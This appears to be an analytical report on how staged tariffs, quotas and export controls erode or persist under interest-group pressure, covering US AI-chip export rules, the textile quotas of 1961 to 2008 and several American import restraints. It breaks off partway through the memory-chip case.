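# How long staged export controls and trade protection last under interest-group pressure

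## What a staged trade or export-control regime is, and how one ends

A staged regime is a trade restriction whose strictness changes by published steps. For example, a government might put a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel and announce that the rate will fall by five points a year until it reaches zero. The tariff lets domestic steelmakers charge more, so every year they have a reason to ask for a delay of the next cut. The same government might let its chipmakers export freely up to a certain computing speed and require a licence for anything faster. The chipmakers lose sales while that limit stays where it is, so, unlike the steelmakers, they ask the government to raise or remove it.

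The steel tariff is a protective regime, a restriction on imports that shields domestic producers. The chip limit is a control regime, a restriction on exports meant to keep a technology from certain countries or users. The results of a protective regime are easier to see, because anyone can count the steel mills that stay open behind a tariff. The gain from a chip limit is that a foreign army or laboratory has less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so supporters and opponents of a control regime can argue for years about whether it has any effect.

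### Steps by date, by performance and by country

Staging by date suits tariffs and quotas. The rate falls or the quota grows on fixed days, and the restriction ends if nobody acts. Anyone who wants it to continue has to win a new decision, which can be easier than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) gives an early example from export law. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to expire in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it, largely without amendment, for almost twenty years.

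Staging by performance level uses a threshold, the level above which an item needs an export licence. A threshold has no end date, but in an industry that improves quickly, a fixed one becomes stricter over time. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units of speed, an ordinary office computer scores 250, and speeds double every two years. After four years, new office computers will score 1,000, and a rule aimed at supercomputers will soon cover office equipment. Sellers must therefore ask for a higher threshold just to keep the market they had.

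A government can also use performance limits to sort licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, set such limits in January 2026 for chips bound for China. Under its rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 (roughly, arithmetic operations per second, weighted by the length of the numbers) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres, falls below both limits. BIS starts from the presumption that it will refuse applications for faster chips.

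The third method sorts destinations into country tiers, groups of countries that face the same export conditions. One standing American permission for low-risk destinations has two tiers, and exporters may use it to send a wider range of goods to the first than to the second. A buyer in a strict tier can get around the limits by ordering through a firm in a lenient one. BIS cited the risk of such diversion in November 2026, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The American chip rules combine performance levels with country groups, so a firm can seek either a higher performance limit or a more lenient group for a customer's country.

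### Why a small group out-organises a large one

Suppose the steel tariff costs each of 50 million households $4 a year, or $200 million in all, and ten steelmakers collect $120 million of it, or $12 million each. That $12 million is a rent, extra profit that exists only because a restriction keeps supply short. A steelmaker that spends $1 million on lobbyists and wins another year of the tariff comes out $11 million ahead. A household that spends an afternoon writing to its representative stands to save only $4, and it would save the same $4 if other households did the writing, so most households sensibly do nothing. Ten firms can also meet and see which of them has not paid its share of the lobbying. Formal models of lobbying add refinements, but this arithmetic makes up most of the argument.

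In a control regime, the same imbalance works against the restriction, because the sellers bear the loss while any gain in security is spread over a whole population. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. A year earlier, it had led a successful campaign to strip from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before any went to China. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing that the firm had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Banks was a party to the fight, so his figure deserves some caution. If it is right, the campaign cost about a fifth of one per cent of a single quarter's sales to China.

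The imbalance has limits. A carmaker that buys steel in bulk is as well organised as the steelmaker, and it opposes the tariff. An export-control regime can also gain organised supporters. American firms short of AI chips, for example, stood to benefit from the measure Banks proposed. The number of people on each side therefore predicts little unless one also knows which of them belong to a firm or association that already follows the issue.

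### Four ways a regime goes off its published course

A regime erodes when many small changes or exceptions loosen it while it stays formally in force. For example, a country might forbid the export of drones that can fly for more than an hour. Its trade ministry might then exempt farm drones, then hospital drones, then any drone bound for one of forty friendly countries. After six years the ban would still be law, but nine in ten drones that can fly that long would be exported without a licence.

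With capture, too, the rules stay, but they come to serve the firms or governments they were meant to restrain. Suppose the drone ministry, short of engineers, asks the three largest manufacturers to draft the technical definition of flight time. They define it as flight time with a full load of cargo, which puts their own heavy models below the hour but leaves a small rival's light model, which carries little, above it. The large firms now have a reason to defend the restriction, because it binds their rival's model and not theirs. In practice capture and erosion can be hard to tell apart, since both may arrive as a string of exceptions, but it helps to look at who benefits. An exception suggests erosion if it is open to every exporter, and capture if it fits only the firms that helped to write it.

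A reversal is a single decision that ends a restriction or restores one that a government had lifted. Reversals are distinguished by their speed, and another single decision can undo them. For example, a new minister might sign an order that removes the licence requirement for drone exports the next day, then restore the restriction eight months later after one of the drones turns up in a war.

A restriction is entrenched when it outlasts its announced end or its original reason. For example, a parliament might grant bicycle makers a ten-year tariff so they can modernise their factories. By year eight every factory has either modernised or closed, but the parliament still extends the tariff in years ten, fifteen and twenty. Export controls can become entrenched in the same way. After the Second World War, Congress kept the wartime controls chiefly to stop foreign demand from driving up prices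 at home. Short-supply controls outlived the shortages by decades. Those still in force in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, included controls on exports of unprocessed western red cedar and of horses shipped by sea.

Control regimes also grow, and that growth can shorten their lives. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their technology embargo on the Soviet bloc. The article argues that controls meant to be narrow tend to widen, because civilian and military technology overlap and because politicians add targets. In its account, this growth weakens the regime, because a longer list is harder to enforce and gives allied suppliers more reason to defect.

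### What counts as lasting

A regime can remain in law without having any effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule stayed in law for almost two years, but exporters never had to comply with it because BIS made its announcement shortly before compliance was due to begin.

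A restriction can also outlast the law that authorized it. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which authorized American controls on civilian technology, lapsed repeatedly, and each time the President kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and using emergency economic powers. The controls relied on those powers from 1994 to 2018, apart from a ten-month renewal of the Act in 2000 and 2001.

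A regime that is still in force, both in law and in practice, may fail at its purpose. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that it plainly failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military equal. Its success is less clear if the aim was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, because the lead lasted but Soviet economic inefficiency may explain more of it than the embargo does. Part of the difficulty is leakage, the share of restricted goods, or of their use, that reaches the restricted party anyway. Leakage includes remote access, in which a customer in a restricted country rents chips in another country over a network without importing them.

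A planned phase-out should be judged by whether it follows its published schedule, not by how long it lasts. A tariff due to end after ten years has failed as a staged regime if it is still in force after twenty, however stable it looks. The fair test of duration is whether the restriction stayed as strict as the government announced, for as long as it announced. Whether the restriction achieved its purpose is a separate question, since a regime can keep to its schedule without achieving its purpose, or achieve its purpose without keeping to its schedule.

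### The American licensing system

The Constitution forbids any tax on exports, so American governments have limited exports through bans, quotas and licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the present system and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the system. The office was part of the agency that promotes American exports until the Reagan administration separated the two in 1985.

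Controlled goods appear on the Commerce Control List, each with a classification number and a stated reason for control. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most sales don't need one. The Congressional Research Service found that goods on the list made up 13.7 per cent of American exports by value in 2019, but only 0.4 per cent of exports, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. Many listed goods can go to most countries freely. Others are exported under a licence exception, a standing permission to ship a controlled item under stated conditions without applying for an individual licence. Exceptions are a convenient way to weaken controls because they leave the list unchanged. Regulators can also withdraw them quickly. The November 2026 rule removed two exceptions for AI chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The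 Cloud* (2026).

When a sale does need a licence, BIS reviews the application, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review it too. If they disagree, the dispute can be escalated through three committees to the President. In 2019 BIS approved about 85 per cent of applications for physical goods, denied just over 1 per cent and returned the rest without action. These figures understate how restrictive the system is, because exporters usually don't apply when they know a sale has no chance of approval. Much also depends on the review policy. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, but under a presumption of denial BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers regard this presumption as an effective ban. BIS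 can therefore open or close a market by changing only the review policy, without altering a threshold. It expected its January 2026 change for chips to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

An exporter can also contest a refusal by showing foreign availability, meaning that the restricted buyer can get a comparable item from suppliers in another country. If the foreign supply is large enough, American firms lose sales under the control and the buyer still gets the item. Since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability.

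The Entity List adds restrictions on named foreign firms, institutes and individuals. Exporters need a licence to sell them specified items, and for most listed parties BIS presumes denial. BIS first published the list in 1997 to identify organisations that diverted goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy, and the list held 1,644 entries in the 2020 fiscal year. After a sale, officials can make a post-shipment verification visit to check that the item is where the exporter said it would be.

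### What the executive can change without Congress

The executive controls almost all of these settings. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export-control decisions, with narrow exceptions, from the ordinary federal rules on public notice, public comment and judicial review. The President must notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the regulations, but does not need the consent of either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that freedom twice in 2026, when its January rule on chips for China and a second rule in November each took effect on the day of publication. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access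 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, so the drafting can also move between departments.

Two legal limits remain, both hard to enforce: the Constitution bans export taxes, and the 2018 Act forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25 per cent. His administration then collected the money as an import tariff when the chips entered the United States for a required inspection. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service called it debatable whether this arrangement respects either limit. It also noted that the sellers have little reason to sue, since the government might respond to a loss in court by refusing their licences.

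Congress can take back control of the settings by passing a law. As of early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), one would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, another would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the third would target smuggling. The article also reports that some legislators favour location verification (technical evidence of where a chip is, sent by the chip or its host machine) to address smuggling. A rule written into statute is harder for a president to reverse, but also harder to adjust when the technology changes.

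### How the cases were chosen

Two of the eight cases below are protective regimes: the international quotas on textiles and clothing, and a group of four American import restraints with end dates. The other six are control regimes: CoCom, the separate export limits on computers, encryption software, commercial satellites and AI chips for China, and the country limits on AI chips. Each case had published rules that changed in stages, organised groups with money at stake, and a record of what happened to the rules under pressure.

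Those criteria favour well-known disputes, because historians have little to study when a tariff expires on schedule or officials adjust a threshold each year without complaint. The eight cases can show how lobbying, a foreign supplier or a change of president loosened a particular regime, but not how often staged regimes fail, because successes that drew no dispute are missing from the sample.

Most of the cases are also American. They share one constitution, one Congress and, for the export controls, one line of statutes and largely one licensing office, so a pattern common to all of them may be specific to the US government. The cases are not independent of each other either. CoCom's rules overlapped with the computer limits, and officials who wrote the AI chip controls used tools that earlier disputes had shaped. The two AI cases are also unfinished, and the latest major rule was less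 than three weeks old in early December 2026.

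## Textile and clothing quotas, 1961 to 2008

For more than forty years, rich countries limited how much cloth and clothing they bought from poorer ones, under arrangements that were supposed to be temporary. A Short-Term Arrangement on cotton textiles in 1961 grew into the Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974, which governments repeatedly renewed for twenty years. In 1994 they signed the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which removed the quotas in four stages over ten years. The last quotas ended on schedule on 1 January 2005. However, the importing countries had kept most of the quotas that actually restricted trade until then, and later that year the United States and the European Union imposed new limits on Chinese textiles and clothing.

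### How a temporary arrangement lasted

The quotas began with American pressure on Japan, which agreed after a dispute in 1955–57 to limit its textile exports for five years. Britain obtained a similar "voluntary" limit from Hong Kong in 1958 by threatening to impose quotas below the existing volume of trade (Francois 2010, *Comment on "China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement"*). Such deals technically broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. In 1960 GATT's members accepted "market disruption" as a reason to restrict a particular product from a particular country. A Short-Term Arrangement followed in 1961 and a five-year Long-Term Arrangement in 1962, both covering only cotton.

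The United States wanted to limit imports of other fibres as well as cotton. It tried and failed to get an agreement on wool between 1963 and 1965, then negotiated limits on wool and man-made fibres with Asian suppliers between 1969 and 1971. Meanwhile, governments extended the cotton arrangement for three years in 1967, three more in 1970, and then another three months until its replacement was ready. The replacement, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, took effect on 1 January 1974 for four years and extended the system to other fibres. An importing country could now impose a quota, by agreement with the exporter or on its own, when imports surged or threatened to surge.

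In 1977 the United States and the European Economic Community settled their quotas with individual developing countries before agreeing to extend the arrangement for four more years. The 1981 renewal added five years, and the United States used it to negotiate tougher quotas because a rising dollar was increasing imports. The 1986 renewal added another five, timed to end with the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations that began that year. The talks overran, so governments extended the arrangement again in 1991 and 1993. Francois names the governments behind these steps but not the companies that lobbied them.

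Exporting countries accepted the quotas partly because they feared harsher restrictions, as Hong Kong had in 1958. In return, importing governments agreed not to support anti-dumping cases while the arrangement ran. Such cases can lead to extra duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply. Importing countries could drop their quotas, but not always permanently. Sweden ended its textile quotas in 1991 but had to restore them when it joined the European Union.

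### Who collected the quota rents

Exporters had another reason to tolerate the quotas, because they could collect the price increase that the quotas caused. Suppose a shirt costs $6 to make and bring to the port in Hong Kong, and a quota keeps so many shirts out of the American market that importers will pay $9. If the United States had used a tariff instead, its treasury would have collected the extra $3. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, exporting governments administered the quotas by issuing licences, so the $3 went to the licence holders, or to the exporting government if it auctioned the licences.

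Economists measure such a rent by its export tax equivalent, the export tax that would raise the price by the same amount. They calculate it by dividing the price of a licence by the price of the good without the licence. For the shirt, $3 divided by $6 gives an export tax equivalent of 50 per cent. Hong Kong let firms trade their licences, which gave each licence a market price. China's trade ministry auctioned only a small share of its licences and gave out most of the rest according to firms' past performance, including whether they had filled at least 90 per cent of their previous quota.

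The quotas also protected small exporting countries from competition with large ones. A buyer who couldn't get enough trousers from China might order them from Bangladesh or Lesotho instead. Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott (2010), in *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles*, conclude that a regime meant to protect American manufacturers had come to guarantee smaller developing countries a place in the American market as well. The regime therefore had support in both importing and exporting countries, and near the end of the phase-out some developing countries tried to block the removal of the last quotas.

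### The four stages of the phase-out

Developing countries as a group still wanted the quotas gone. The declaration that opened the Uruguay Round in 1986 promised to bring textiles under ordinary GATT rules eventually, and Francois considers that promise critical in persuading developing countries to join the new WTO. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing set a schedule for fulfilling it. At each stage, an importing country had to free products that made up a set share of its 1990 import volume and let its remaining quotas grow faster.

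| Date | Share of 1990 import volume to free | Increase in the growth rate of remaining quotas | New yearly growth of a quota that had grown by 6% | Product codes freed by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% | 6.96% | 318 |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 25% | 8.70% | 744 |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 27% | 11.05% | 745 |
| 1 January 2005 | 49% | none left | none left | 2,978 |

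The increases applied to the growth rate, not to the quota itself. A quota that had grown by 6 per cent a year would grow by 6.96 per cent a year from 1995 (6 × 1.16) and by 8.7 per cent a year from 1998 (6.96 × 1.25). Over the ten years it would grow to about 2.3 times its original size. A quota that had grown by 1 per cent a year would grow by only about 16 per cent in total over the same period. Small suppliers received each increase one stage early.

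The importing country could choose which products to free at each stage, as long as it included some yarn, some fabric, some made-up articles such as curtains and table linen, and some clothing. The percentages applied to imports of all products the agreement listed, including those that had never faced a quota.

### How an importer could meet its targets without opening its market

A hypothetical country imported 100 million square metres of listed textiles in 1990. Of these, 30 million had no quota. Another 20 million came in under quotas so large that exporters never filled them. The remaining 50 million came in under binding quotas, meaning that exporters would have sent more if allowed.

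In 1995 the country must free 16 million square metres, and it picks goods that never had a quota. In 1998 it must free 17 million, and it picks the last 14 million without a quota and 3 million under generous quotas. In 2002 it must free 18 million, and it picks the remaining 17 million under generous quotas and 1 million under binding ones. It has now freed 51 per cent of its imports, as scheduled, but only 2 per cent of the trade that its quotas were restricting. The other 49 million square metres become free on the last day.

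The American figures show the same pattern, though less extreme. In 1990 the United States imported 17.1 billion square metres of products that the agreement later covered (officials convert each garment into an area of cloth). Only 12.2 billion of that was subject to quotas, according to Brambilla and colleagues. The other 4.9 billion, 29 per cent of the total, was enough to cover the whole first stage and most of the second. On these figures, the United States could have reached 2002 by freeing only about 0.7 billion square metres of restricted goods, or 6 per cent of them. The rule about including all four groups of products may have forced it to free somewhat more. In the first stage it freed products such as tents and life jackets, on which it had never had a quota, and it left 62 per cent of its product codes until 2005.

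### Why the American barrier against China rose

China joined the WTO only in December 2001, so it gained nothing from the first two stages when they took effect. On 1 January 2002 the United States removed its quotas on Chinese goods from the first three stages all at once. Between 1994 and 2004, the remaining American quotas on Chinese textiles grew by 33 per cent and those on Chinese clothing by 41 per cent, while China's economy grew by about 170 per cent. American quotas on Indonesian goods more than doubled over the same period.

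A quota can grow every year and still become more restrictive if the exporter's capacity grows faster. Francois reports estimates that the American quotas on Chinese clothing were equivalent to an export tax of 43 per cent in 1996 and 48 per cent in 2004. In the European Union the equivalent tax fell from about 49 to 19 per cent, and in Canada from 30 per cent to zero. The levels are uncertain. In an earlier estimate by the same researchers, the American figure for clothing also rose, but from 67 per cent in 2002 to 112 per cent in 2004.

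The approaching end date also made the quotas temporarily tighter. In most years exporters could borrow a little from the next year's quota to fill extra orders. In 2004, the last year before the limit ended, they could not, because there was no 2005 quota to borrow from.

### What happened when the quotas ended

Brambilla and colleagues studied the effects using reports that the US Office of Textiles and Apparel had used to track each country's quotas and exports. The reports cover 71 countries from 1984 to 2004, except 1986. The researchers counted a quota as binding if the country shipped more than 90 per cent of what the quota allowed. By that measure, 64 per cent of China's quotas were binding, compared with 30 per cent each for South Korea and Taiwan. They then compared changes in each region's exports to the United States between products where China's quotas had been binding and products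 where they had not.

In 2005 China's exports of textiles and clothing to the United States rose by 39 per cent in quantity, and its exports of the goods freed from quotas that January rose by 271 per cent. Other countries' combined exports of those goods fell by 2 per cent. East Asia's fell by 24 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa's by 16 per cent, while South Asia's rose by 20 per cent. In the products where China's quotas had been binding, average exports fell for 102 of 143 other countries. The fall was statistically significant for 54 of them, and eight countries had a significant rise.

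Lesotho is an example of the damage a sudden end could do to a country that had built factories under the quotas. Its textile and clothing exports to the United States nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004, to $455 million, and the number of factories rose from 21 to 47. American trade preferences for Africa helped by letting factories there use Asian cloth. In the year after the quotas ended, exports fell by 14 per cent, a quarter of the factories closed and employment fell by 30 per cent. A stronger South African currency contributed to the region's losses, so the end of the quotas probably doesn't explain all of them.

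The end of the quotas may not explain all of China's gain either. China's exports of newly freed products rose by an average of 261 per cent even where its quotas had not been binding, compared with 463 per cent where they had. Some of the growth may therefore have come from falling costs or other changes in China. But the 90 per cent test can miss a restrictive quota. If a government gives licences to firms that can't use them, the quota goes partly unfilled while better firms are still shut out.

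China's response was foreseeable, since its exports of third-stage goods had already quadrupled in 2002, when the United States removed the quotas on them. Some exporters may also have rushed shipments because they doubted free trade would last. Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, suggest that Chinese firms may have raised their exports in 2005 to try to get larger allocations under any future quotas.

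### The new limits on Chinese goods, 2005 to 2008

China had accepted a special safeguard when it joined the WTO. Until 31 December 2008, this safeguard let other members seek temporary limits on Chinese textiles if they could show that the goods were disrupting their markets or threatening to do so. American textile and clothing associations used it at once and won new limits on 22 groups of products. The European Union had brought back quotas of its own by the middle of 2005. In return for China's agreement, the United States promised to "exercise restraint" in seeking any more.

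The new American limits were far looser than the old ones. In 2004 the quota for Chinese cotton trousers was 2.4 million dozen pairs. China shipped 18.4 million dozen in 2005, and the new limit for 2006 was 19.7 million dozen, eight times the old quota and slightly more than China's 2005 shipments. The limit rose to 22.6 million dozen in 2007 and 25.4 million dozen in 2008. A few limits did force a reduction, such as the 2006 limit on swimwear, which was about a quarter below China's 2005 shipments. For most products, though, the safeguards let China keep its 2005 gains and slowed its growth after that.

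The limits stayed in force until the end of 2008, the last date the safeguard allowed. They gave American manufacturers about three more years of partial protection against one supplier, but did not restore the old system of quotas on dozens of countries.

### Who held China's licences

The rents from a quota can go to the most efficient exporters or to firms with good connections. Khandelwal and colleagues used the end of the quotas to find out which had happened in China. Officially, the government gave licences to firms that had filled their quotas the year before, but favouritism was widespread, especially in the 1980s. The government gave licences to firms run by people connected to the army in return for political support, and increased their allocations after the army backed it in the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Firms could not legally sell licences to one another, but there was a black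 market. From 2000 the government let some firms bid at auction for up to 30 per cent of the quota for certain goods.

The study uses Chinese customs records for individual firms. Its main sample is 359 product categories that faced a quota in one or two of the American, European and Canadian markets, but not all three. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, faced a quota in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. If a change in Chinese wages or technology had caused the export boom, pyjama exports to all three markets should have grown, whereas if the removal of quotas had caused it, the growth should have come mainly in the United States and Canada.

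For all products with a quota in any of the three markets, the value of exports to quota-free markets grew by 28 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 29 per cent in 2005. Exports to markets with quotas grew in value by 17 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 119 per cent in 2005. The growth rate therefore rose by 1 percentage point in the quota-free markets and by 102 points in the markets with quotas. Shocks common to both groups can't explain the 101-point difference.

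When the quotas ended, firms that already exported a product under quota lost an average of 12 percentage points of market share, relative to the same products in quota-free markets. State-owned firms lost 15 points in all, which private Chinese and foreign-owned firms gained. If China had auctioned all its licences, the firms already exporting under quota should have grown most, because the most productive firms could have paid the most for licences and would have held them in 2004. The new exporters also charged less. After an adjustment for quality, the entry of new sellers and exit of old ones accounted for about two-thirds of the relative fall in prices.

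A simulation based on these results attributes 71 per cent of the productivity gain among China's textile exporters to the end of the licensing system and 29 per cent to the end of the quotas themselves. This split is much less certain than the shift in market share. Officials' actual licence assignments could not be observed, so the study used a rough model of political allocation that fitted the pattern of new entrants. The newcomers' productivity could not be measured for each firm either, so it was inferred from their prices and ownership. Officials may also have had other aims, such as spreading jobs across provinces. Even so, the results suggest that many Chinese licence holders had reason to want the quotas to continue, because they could not compete without them.

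### A gamed schedule and a firm end date

The phase-out ended on schedule, but it can look like a failure. The importing countries met the requirements of the first stages largely on paper, and the American barrier against Chinese clothing rose when it was supposed to fall. Francois concludes that governments had "basically deferred rather than managed in stages" the problem of Chinese competition. This resembles capture, because the importing governments shielded their own producers for as long as possible by using rules that were meant to restrain those governments.

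But the agreement allowed countries to remove their quotas early. Under the same rules, Canada had cut its barrier against Chinese clothing to zero by 2004, and Norway gave up binding quotas as soon as the phase-out began. The choice of products caused only part of the American delay. China's late entry into the WTO and its very fast growth would have left a large gap to close in 2005 even if the United States had freed its most sensitive goods earlier.

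The phase-out was arguably a success because all the quotas ended when the agreement said they would, despite opposition from manufacturers in rich countries and from some small exporters. The quotas had outlived every earlier expiry date since 1961. The safeguards that followed covered one country and a limited list of goods, and they also ended on time. The most likely reason is that the legal default had changed. Before 1995, the restrictions lapsed unless governments renewed them, but exporters had good reason to accept each renewal because importers could threaten them with harsher limits. After 1995, an importer that wanted to keep its quotas would have had to reopen the bargain that had brought developing countries into the WTO.

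On balance, the end date deserves more weight than the weak early stages, because the quotas did not return. The early stages were weak mostly because goods that were not under quota also counted towards the agreement's targets, so the United States could meet its first target without freeing any restricted imports. If only goods under quota had counted, it would have had to free about 2 billion square metres of them in 1995.

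## Four American import restraints with end dates

The textile quotas ended on time because an importing government would have had to reopen a treaty to keep them. When the United States protects a single industry, its own government usually controls the end date, so the protected firms can ask it for more time. But two of the four restraints below ended early, and only one continued past its first term with its protection intact.

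| Restraint | Published rates | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy motorcycles, 1983 | Extra duty of 45, 35, 20, 15 and 10% | April 1988 | Ended in October 1987 |
| Japanese memory chips, 1986 | Minimum prices, reset every quarter | Mid-1991 | Minimum prices dropped in 1991; other terms renewed for five years |
| Steel, 2002 | 30, 24 and 18% on flat steel | March 2005 | Ended in December 2003 |
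| Solar cells and panels, 2018 | 30, 25, 20 and 15%, then 14.75, 14.5, 14.25 and 14% | February 2022, later February 2026 | Ended in February 2026; a new tariff and minimum prices began in December 2026 |

### How safeguard law works

The motorcycle, steel and solar restraints were safeguards, temporary limits on imports that have risen fast enough to injure a domestic industry. The government doesn't have to show that foreign sellers did anything unfair. A firm or union petitions the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent agency. The commissioners vote on whether increased imports of the product are, or threaten to become, a substantial cause of serious injury to domestic producers. If they vote yes, they recommend a remedy, and the President decides what to impose.

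Since 1995 the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has normally limited a safeguard to four years, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. A government may extend the safeguard to a total of eight years if it finds that the industry still needs protection to prevent or remedy serious injury. Governments must also gradually loosen any safeguard that lasts more than a year, though the agreement sets no minimum size for each step.

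When a safeguard expires, a government must wait as long as the safeguard lasted, and at least two years, before using another on the same product, according to *Safeguards*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI). A government that uses all eight years must wait another eight. The limits on Chinese clothing after 2005 came from a separate safeguard with its own expiry date.

### Motorcycles: the protected firm asks for an early end

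Harley-Davidson petitioned for protection in September 1982, when importers, dealers and manufacturers held about a year's supply of unsold heavy motorcycles. Two of the three commissioners who voted found a threat of serious injury. *Motorcycle Import Relief Determination* (Reagan, 1983) set an extra duty of 45 per cent on motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres, falling to 10 per cent in the fifth year. This raised the total tariff from 4.4 to 49.4 per cent in the first year, according to RevZilla's *Motorcycle tariffs and Harley-Davidson*.

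A limited number of motorcycles could still enter without the extra duty. The first-year quotas were 6,000 for Japan, 5,000 for West Germany and 4,000 for all other countries combined, and each quota grew annually. Imports from Japan exceeded their quota every year and those from other countries never did, so in practice only Japanese motorcycles paid the extra duty.

Japanese manufacturers responded by shrinking their engines to 699 cubic centimetres. According to USITC's *Heavyweight Motorcycles* (1987), imports of Japanese motorcycles between 490 and 700 cubic centimetres rose from 69,811 in the last nine months of 1983 to 138,524 in 1984 and 170,014 in 1985. By 1986, imports above 700 cubic centimetres were 83 per cent below their 1982 volume. Some of that fall occurred because American purchases of heavy motorcycles halved.

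In May 1986 Harley-Davidson told the government that it needed all five years of protection, partly because its Japanese competitors were evading the duty. Ten months later it asked the government to cancel the last year. Its unions supported the request, and so did Honda, which both imported motorcycles and assembled them in Ohio. Nobody came to the Commission's hearing to object. All five commissioners advised that ending the duty early would not significantly harm the industry, and Reagan (1987) removed it in October, six months ahead of schedule.

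Harley-Davidson had improved. It reported that 99 per cent of its motorcycles now left the assembly line without a defect, up from about half in 1981, and it had restructured its debt. But Alfred Eckes, the only commissioner left from the 1983 decision, doubted that the industry had recovered. Much of the work on the company's new engine predated the tariff. The industry as a whole lost more money on heavy motorcycles in 1986 than in 1982, and Harley-Davidson had missed the sales and profit targets in its own 1982 brief. Given those targets, Eckes found the request "difficult to understand".

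The declining rate probably explains much of it. On a motorcycle worth $5,000 at the port, the extra duty added $2,250 in the first year but only $500 in the fifth, and manufacturers could avoid even that by fitting a slightly smaller engine. Harley-Davidson already had orders for nearly all of that year's planned production, so it gave up little. In May 1987 it also filed to sell two million new shares, and it may have wanted to show investors that it no longer needed protection, though that motive is a guess.

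Reagan also benefited from the request, which he often cited as proof that the country did not need stricter trade laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Motorcycle Tariff Hikes Ended* (1987). Riders had paid higher prices for four years, but they don't appear in the Commission's account as an organised group, so the restraint ended early without pressure from organised buyers.

### Memory chips: minimum prices that enriched the foreign producers

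The 1986 agreement on memory chips settled a group of anti-dumping cases. A firm is dumping if it sells abroad below its home price or below an official estimate of its costs. In 1985 American chipmakers filed cases against their Japanese competitors, and the Commerce Department opened another on its own initiative. The main dispute was over DRAMs, the chips that hold a computer's data while it is running. In March 1986 the department announced provisional duties of 20 to 109 per cent on newer Japanese DRAMs.

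Japan settled to avoid such duties. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 2015) dates the five-year deal to 31 July 1986, and the two governments officially signed it in September. Under the deal, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. In a secret side letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign chipmakers would win just over 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years.

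The minimum prices hurt American computer makers at once. Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the first prices were based on old production data, and that by late September the American price of a common DRAM had almost doubled. Better data brought prices down in the next quarter, but the Japanese government still had to stop its firms from selling too cheaply. Its trade ministry, then called MITI, could do that only by making chips scarcer. It urged firms to produce less and could delay export licences for those that didn't cooperate.

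Many Japanese chipmakers ignored MITI at first. Chips stayed cheap in other Asian countries, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the American border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip. In April 1987 Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools to punish Japan for breaking the agreement. The chipmakers then began to follow MITI's instructions, so the tariffs made the export restraint effective.

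The American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. The Japanese firms kept the extra money, as textile licence holders had kept the quota rents. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 from the next generation of DRAMs alone.

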